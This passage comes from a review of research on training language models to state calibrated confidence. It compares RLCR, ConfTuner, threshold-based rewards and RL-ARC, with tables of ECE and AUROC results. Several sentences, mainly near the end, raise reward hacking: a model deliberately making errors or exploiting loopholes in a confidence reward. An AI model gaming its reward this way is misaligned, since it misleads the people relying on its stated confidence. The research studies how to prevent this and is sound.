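RLCR cut the ECE on the other datasets to about half the base model's, but the remaining 0.21 was still seven times the figure for HotpotQA. The results also varied widely between datasets:

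| Dataset | Accuracy of RLCR model | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 |

The largest calibration errors are on the hardest and easiest sets. The ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA must reflect overconfidence, because the model was right only 12% of the time, and the ECE of 0.30 on CommonsenseQA must reflect underconfidence, because it was right 91% of the time. The model's confidence apparently stayed too close to the levels that suited HotpotQA. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested GPT-3 on new kinds of arithmetic.

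RLVR's low ECE on CommonsenseQA is a coincidence, because the model is always nearly certain and on this test it is nearly always right. RLCR was much better there at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.50.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems instead of HotpotQA gave a similar pattern. On mathematics, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39 for the base model, 0.26 after RLVR and 0.10 after RLCR. On other subjects, it was 0.45, 0.49 and 0.25, respectively.

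RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, so Damani and colleagues tested the two changes separately. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other datasets. When they asked the RLVR model to write one, its ECE fell only to 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on the others. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Skipping the analysis also cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113, so it is a reasonable choice where speed matters.

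Teaching a model to write better analyses can improve its calibration, but here it also lowered accuracy. Before the mathematics training, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This lowered the ECE on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

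### Training a separate judge

A developer could leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to estimate whether the first model's answers are right. Damani and colleagues did this with another copy of Qwen2.5 7B, which read the RLVR model's reasoning and answer. They trained one version with log loss and one with squared error. Log loss is safe here because the second model can't change the answer, so it can't deliberately get it wrong.

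On HotpotQA, these classifiers did almost as well as RLCR, with ECEs of 0.07 and 0.09. When trained and tested on mathematics, they matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

RLCR had its clearest advantage on unfamiliar questions. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.68 on the other datasets, compared with 0.58 and 0.60 for the two classifiers. The classifier trained with log loss had an ECE of 0.24, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21, while the other classifier had 0.33.

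The classifier trained with squared error had an ECE of only 0.06 on SimpleQA, but this too was a coincidence, because it gave low confidence both to SimpleQA answers, which were mostly wrong, and to GSM8K answers, which were mostly right. On GSM8K, the RLVR model was right 80% of the time and the classifier's ECE was 0.63, so its average confidence must have been about 0.17.

Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalize better because one model both solves the problem and judges the solution, or because its confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy improves during training. They don't test these explanations separately. RLCR also takes less compute to use, since a classifier of this kind requires running two large models for every question.

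### Training stated confidence without reinforcement learning

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the squared error through ordinary fine-tuning. The model answers a question and is about to write a confidence from 0 to 100. At that point, their method reads the probability $w_i$ of each possible number $i$ and calculates the average squared error:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i \left(c - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2 .$$

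The loss falls when the model shifts probability toward lower confidence numbers for a wrong answer, or toward higher ones for a right answer. For questions that the model answers correctly two-thirds of the time, the loss is lowest when the model always writes 67.

ConfTuner needs only one answer per question, compared with 30 for P(IK). Its labels are noisier because a lucky guess counts as fully correct, but the noise averages out over many questions. Li and colleagues' training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes on four GPUs.

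The researchers further trained three post-trained models and tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets: GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA (whose questions require unstated reasoning steps).

| Model | HotpotQA ECE | Average ECE, other datasets | Average AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
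| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

The improvement in calibration was again larger on the training dataset than elsewhere, and it depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5 7B remained badly overconfident even on HotpotQA, so a loss that is lowest for calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. The rise in AUROC on the other datasets is more encouraging, because lowering every confidence by the same amount couldn't have caused it.

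The models also learned more than a habit of writing certain numbers. After training only on percentages, Llama 3.1 8B ranked answers better when it had to choose between "high", "medium" and "low". Its average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.65.

In one test, Li and colleagues passed a fixed number of Llama's least confident answers to GPT-4o for revision. Final accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher when they chose those answers by the trained model's confidence instead of the original model's.

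### From thresholds to stated confidence

The threshold scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests could also serve as a training reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this first in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems, put a random threshold in each prompt, and rewarded the model using Kalai and colleagues' formula.

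Training the model with changing thresholds didn't work. It declined to answer about as often whatever the threshold was, and it declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues think the constant changes made the reward too noisy to learn from.

A reward with a single fixed threshold trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. When they then asked the model for its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31.

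Wu and colleagues therefore had the model state a confidence $q$ and applied the thresholds afterwards. The model counts as answering if $q$ is at least $t$, and as abstaining otherwise. They also rescaled the reward so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining $2t - 1$. This keeps the penalty from growing without limit as $t$ approaches 1 but doesn't change which choice is best at any given threshold. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

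$$\int_0^q (2c-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2qc - q^2 = c - (q-c)^2 .$$

This is the RLCR reward. A model that maximises it is ready for any threshold, so a user can choose the level of caution later without retraining the model. The derivation gives another reason why the reward doesn't favour deliberate errors. At each threshold, an answer that is more likely to be correct is at least as good as one that is less likely, so the same is true of the average.

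Wu and colleagues measured success by the ratio of right to wrong answers among those the model gives. Their main measure is the logarithm of the factor by which this ratio improves when the model may abstain, taken over all thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the 4B model scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207. If these are natural logarithms, abstaining multiplied the 4B model's ratio by about 2.2 and GPT-5's by about 1.2.

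That doesn't mean the small model is more reliable than GPT-5, because the score compares each model with itself. A model that makes many errors can improve a lot and still have a worse ratio. The 4B model was also trained on mathematics with this goal, and GPT-5 presumably was not.

The researchers also tested the 4B model, which had been trained only on mathematics, on SimpleQA. Its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its accuracy was much lower. This suggests that some of the training carried over to factual questions. But a model that gets few answers right can achieve a low calibration error by giving every answer low confidence. A comparison of AUROC is needed to show whether the small model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the large models' confidence does.

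Some kinds of training also produce a confidence estimate with almost no extra work. In PPO, a second network called the critic learns to predict the reward a reply will get. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's prediction estimates the probability that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues found this estimate to be a strong baseline, but using it requires keeping the critic, which developers normally have no use for after training.

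### Adding confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and RLCR rewards it for being confident in that case too. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two numbers, its confidence $q$ in the answer and its confidence $r$ in the reasoning. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 (q - r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_2\, r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

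The settings $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine how much the penalty counts. The model loses reward for any difference between its two confidences when its answer is right, and for confidence in its reasoning when its answer is wrong. No one checks the reasoning, so both confidences ultimately depend on whether the final answer is right.

Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and compared the results with those of RLVR and RLCR. The other datasets cover factual questions, science and multi-step reasoning.

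| Model | Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | RLVR | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
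| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | RLVR | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 |

RL-ARC had the lowest ECE in every comparison. Part of this improvement may come from a general lowering of confidence, because with the extra penalty a model no longer maximises its expected reward by stating its actual confidence. If both settings were 0.5 and an answer had a 60% chance of being right, the best confidence to state would be 54%. Lowering confidence helps when models are overconfident, as these mostly were, but it would hurt on questions where they are underconfident. It wouldn't improve AUROC, which on other datasets rose slightly for Qwen3 8B and stayed the same for the other two models.

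The table also shows that RLCR can lower accuracy. It made almost no difference for Qwen3 8B, but the Llama model's accuracy on mathematics problems was 7.4 percentage points lower with RLCR than with RLVR. This model was right only 33% of the time before training, so the drop could be due to RLCR's weak incentive to improve on hard problems. RL-ARC recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

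These experiments largely confirm RLVR's effect on calibration. RLVR lowered the ECE of all three models on mathematics, where accuracy rose. On the other datasets, it raised the ECE from 0.34 to 0.48 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.44 to 0.53 for the Llama model, but only from 0.49 to 0.50 for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen3 8B's calibration had hardly changed when Damani and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA, so how much RLVR harms calibration depends on the training questions and the test as well as the model.

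Lee and Lee also tested the method of Wu and colleagues. On the other datasets, its ECE was close to RLCR's for Qwen2.5 7B (0.22 versus 0.20) but higher for Qwen3 8B (0.31 versus 0.22). Averaging over thresholds gives the same reward as RLCR, so the gap probably comes from how the two methods obtain the confidence. Lee and Lee's version of Wu's method combines several confidences that the model states while reasoning.

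### Do these methods work on the largest models?

These four papers train only models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so none demonstrates its method at frontier scale. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear only for comparison. Li and colleagues used their trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge GPT-4o's answers, which improved the confidence attached to those answers, lowering the average ECE from 0.164 to 0.097, but left GPT-4o itself unchanged.

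Larger models can learn to estimate their own accuracy, as Kadavath and colleagues showed by training a 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer. But their method trained this prediction separately and didn't reward the model's answers. With reinforcement learning, a more capable model may be better at finding loopholes in the reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether a model learns to make deliberate errors depends partly on its size. In theory, the squared-error reward removes the incentive for such errors if the program checking the answers makes no mistakes.
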